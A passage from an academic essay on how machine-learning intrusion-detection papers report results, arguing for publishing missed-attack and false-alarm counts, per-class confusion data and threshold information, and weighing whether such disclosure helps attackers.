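These comparisons apply to one operating point per model. Chakravorty and Elsayed list the models' settings but no decision thresholds, so the models presumably used their software's defaults. A higher threshold might give the tree model far fewer false alarms and a recall closer to 72%. The nearest-neighbour model is less adjustable because it scores each record using the five most similar training records. If each neighbour has an equal vote, the score can take only six values. A curve for each model would show the operating points available to an operator.

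The published counts also merge the seven attack types, so the 828 missed attacks could include every example of a rare type. The published results give the variation across the ten runs with different seeds only for accuracy, whose standard deviation was below 0.2 percentage points. Even 0.2 points is about 215 records, or a quarter of the attacks that the nearest-neighbour model missed.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow for new attacks, because the random split puts records from the same attack in both the training and the test data.

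### Objections to fuller reporting

Conference papers have page limits, so a paper that compares ten models on four datasets can't print 40 tables like the one above. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* describes a workable compromise in which the code records the same full set of counts and scores for every test, the released result tables contain all of them, and the printed tables show the scores that matter for each comparison. For cross-validation, the released files include the scores for each fold, and the counts are totals over all folds.

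Relying only on released files would be risky, though, since Olszewski and colleagues found artifacts for only 40% of the papers they checked. A paper should therefore print at least the missed attacks and false alarms for each model, and the class sizes once per dataset. A reader can rebuild the full two-class confusion matrix from those numbers. They take less space than the accuracy, precision, recall and F1 columns that many papers already print, and they should be in text rather than an image so that other researchers can extract them.

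A full confusion matrix is too large to print when there are hundreds of classes. The matrix for the 2,358 malware families in the EMBER2024 classifier would have 5.6 million cells. But a file can omit the empty cells, and there can't be more non-empty cells than test examples. For example, the study of malware behaviour with 24 families has a matrix of 576 cells, but at most 267 of them are non-zero because it had 267 test samples. The whole matrix can also be computed from the file of individual predictions that paired tests require, so the paper itself can just print a short summary of the per-class scores.

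Some researchers need a single number to rank models, for example on a public leaderboard or when a program chooses among thousands of settings. A ranking number does little harm if the researchers choose it in advance for a stated use and publish the counts next to it. The counts are necessary because the ranking can depend on the share of attacks that researchers put in the test set. In the DS2OS test, the nearest-neighbour model has a higher attack F1 than the tree model, 0.84 compared with 0.59. If both models kept their error rates on a test set in which half the records were attacks, the tree model would lead by 0.96 to 0.84. The order changes when attacks make up about 10% of the records.

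F1 also hides differences that matter to operators. Kampourakis and colleagues point out that two detectors with similar F1 scores can differ substantially in how soon they detect an attack and how many alarms they raise. Few papers measure either. Lamberts and colleagues found a figure for detection delay in only 48 of the 609 industrial papers.

The last objection, that a table of missed attacks shows attackers which ones to use, is weak for most research because the detectors are undeployed prototypes and the test data are public. Anyone can find out which NSL-KDD attacks XGBoost misses by training the model, which took Chakravorty and Elsayed four seconds. Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers test their systems, where possible, against attackers who know how the systems work. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything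 about it except the key.

The argument is stronger for a detector that protects a real organization. Knowing its threshold could help an attacker stay just below the alarm level, and so could a list of the attack types it never detects help an attacker get in. None of the four surveys measured whether published weaknesses have helped attackers, so the size of this risk is unknown. A company could publish the overall counts and give the threshold and the results for each attack type only to customers, under a confidentiality agreement. Customers need those results to decide which attacks they must detect by other means.
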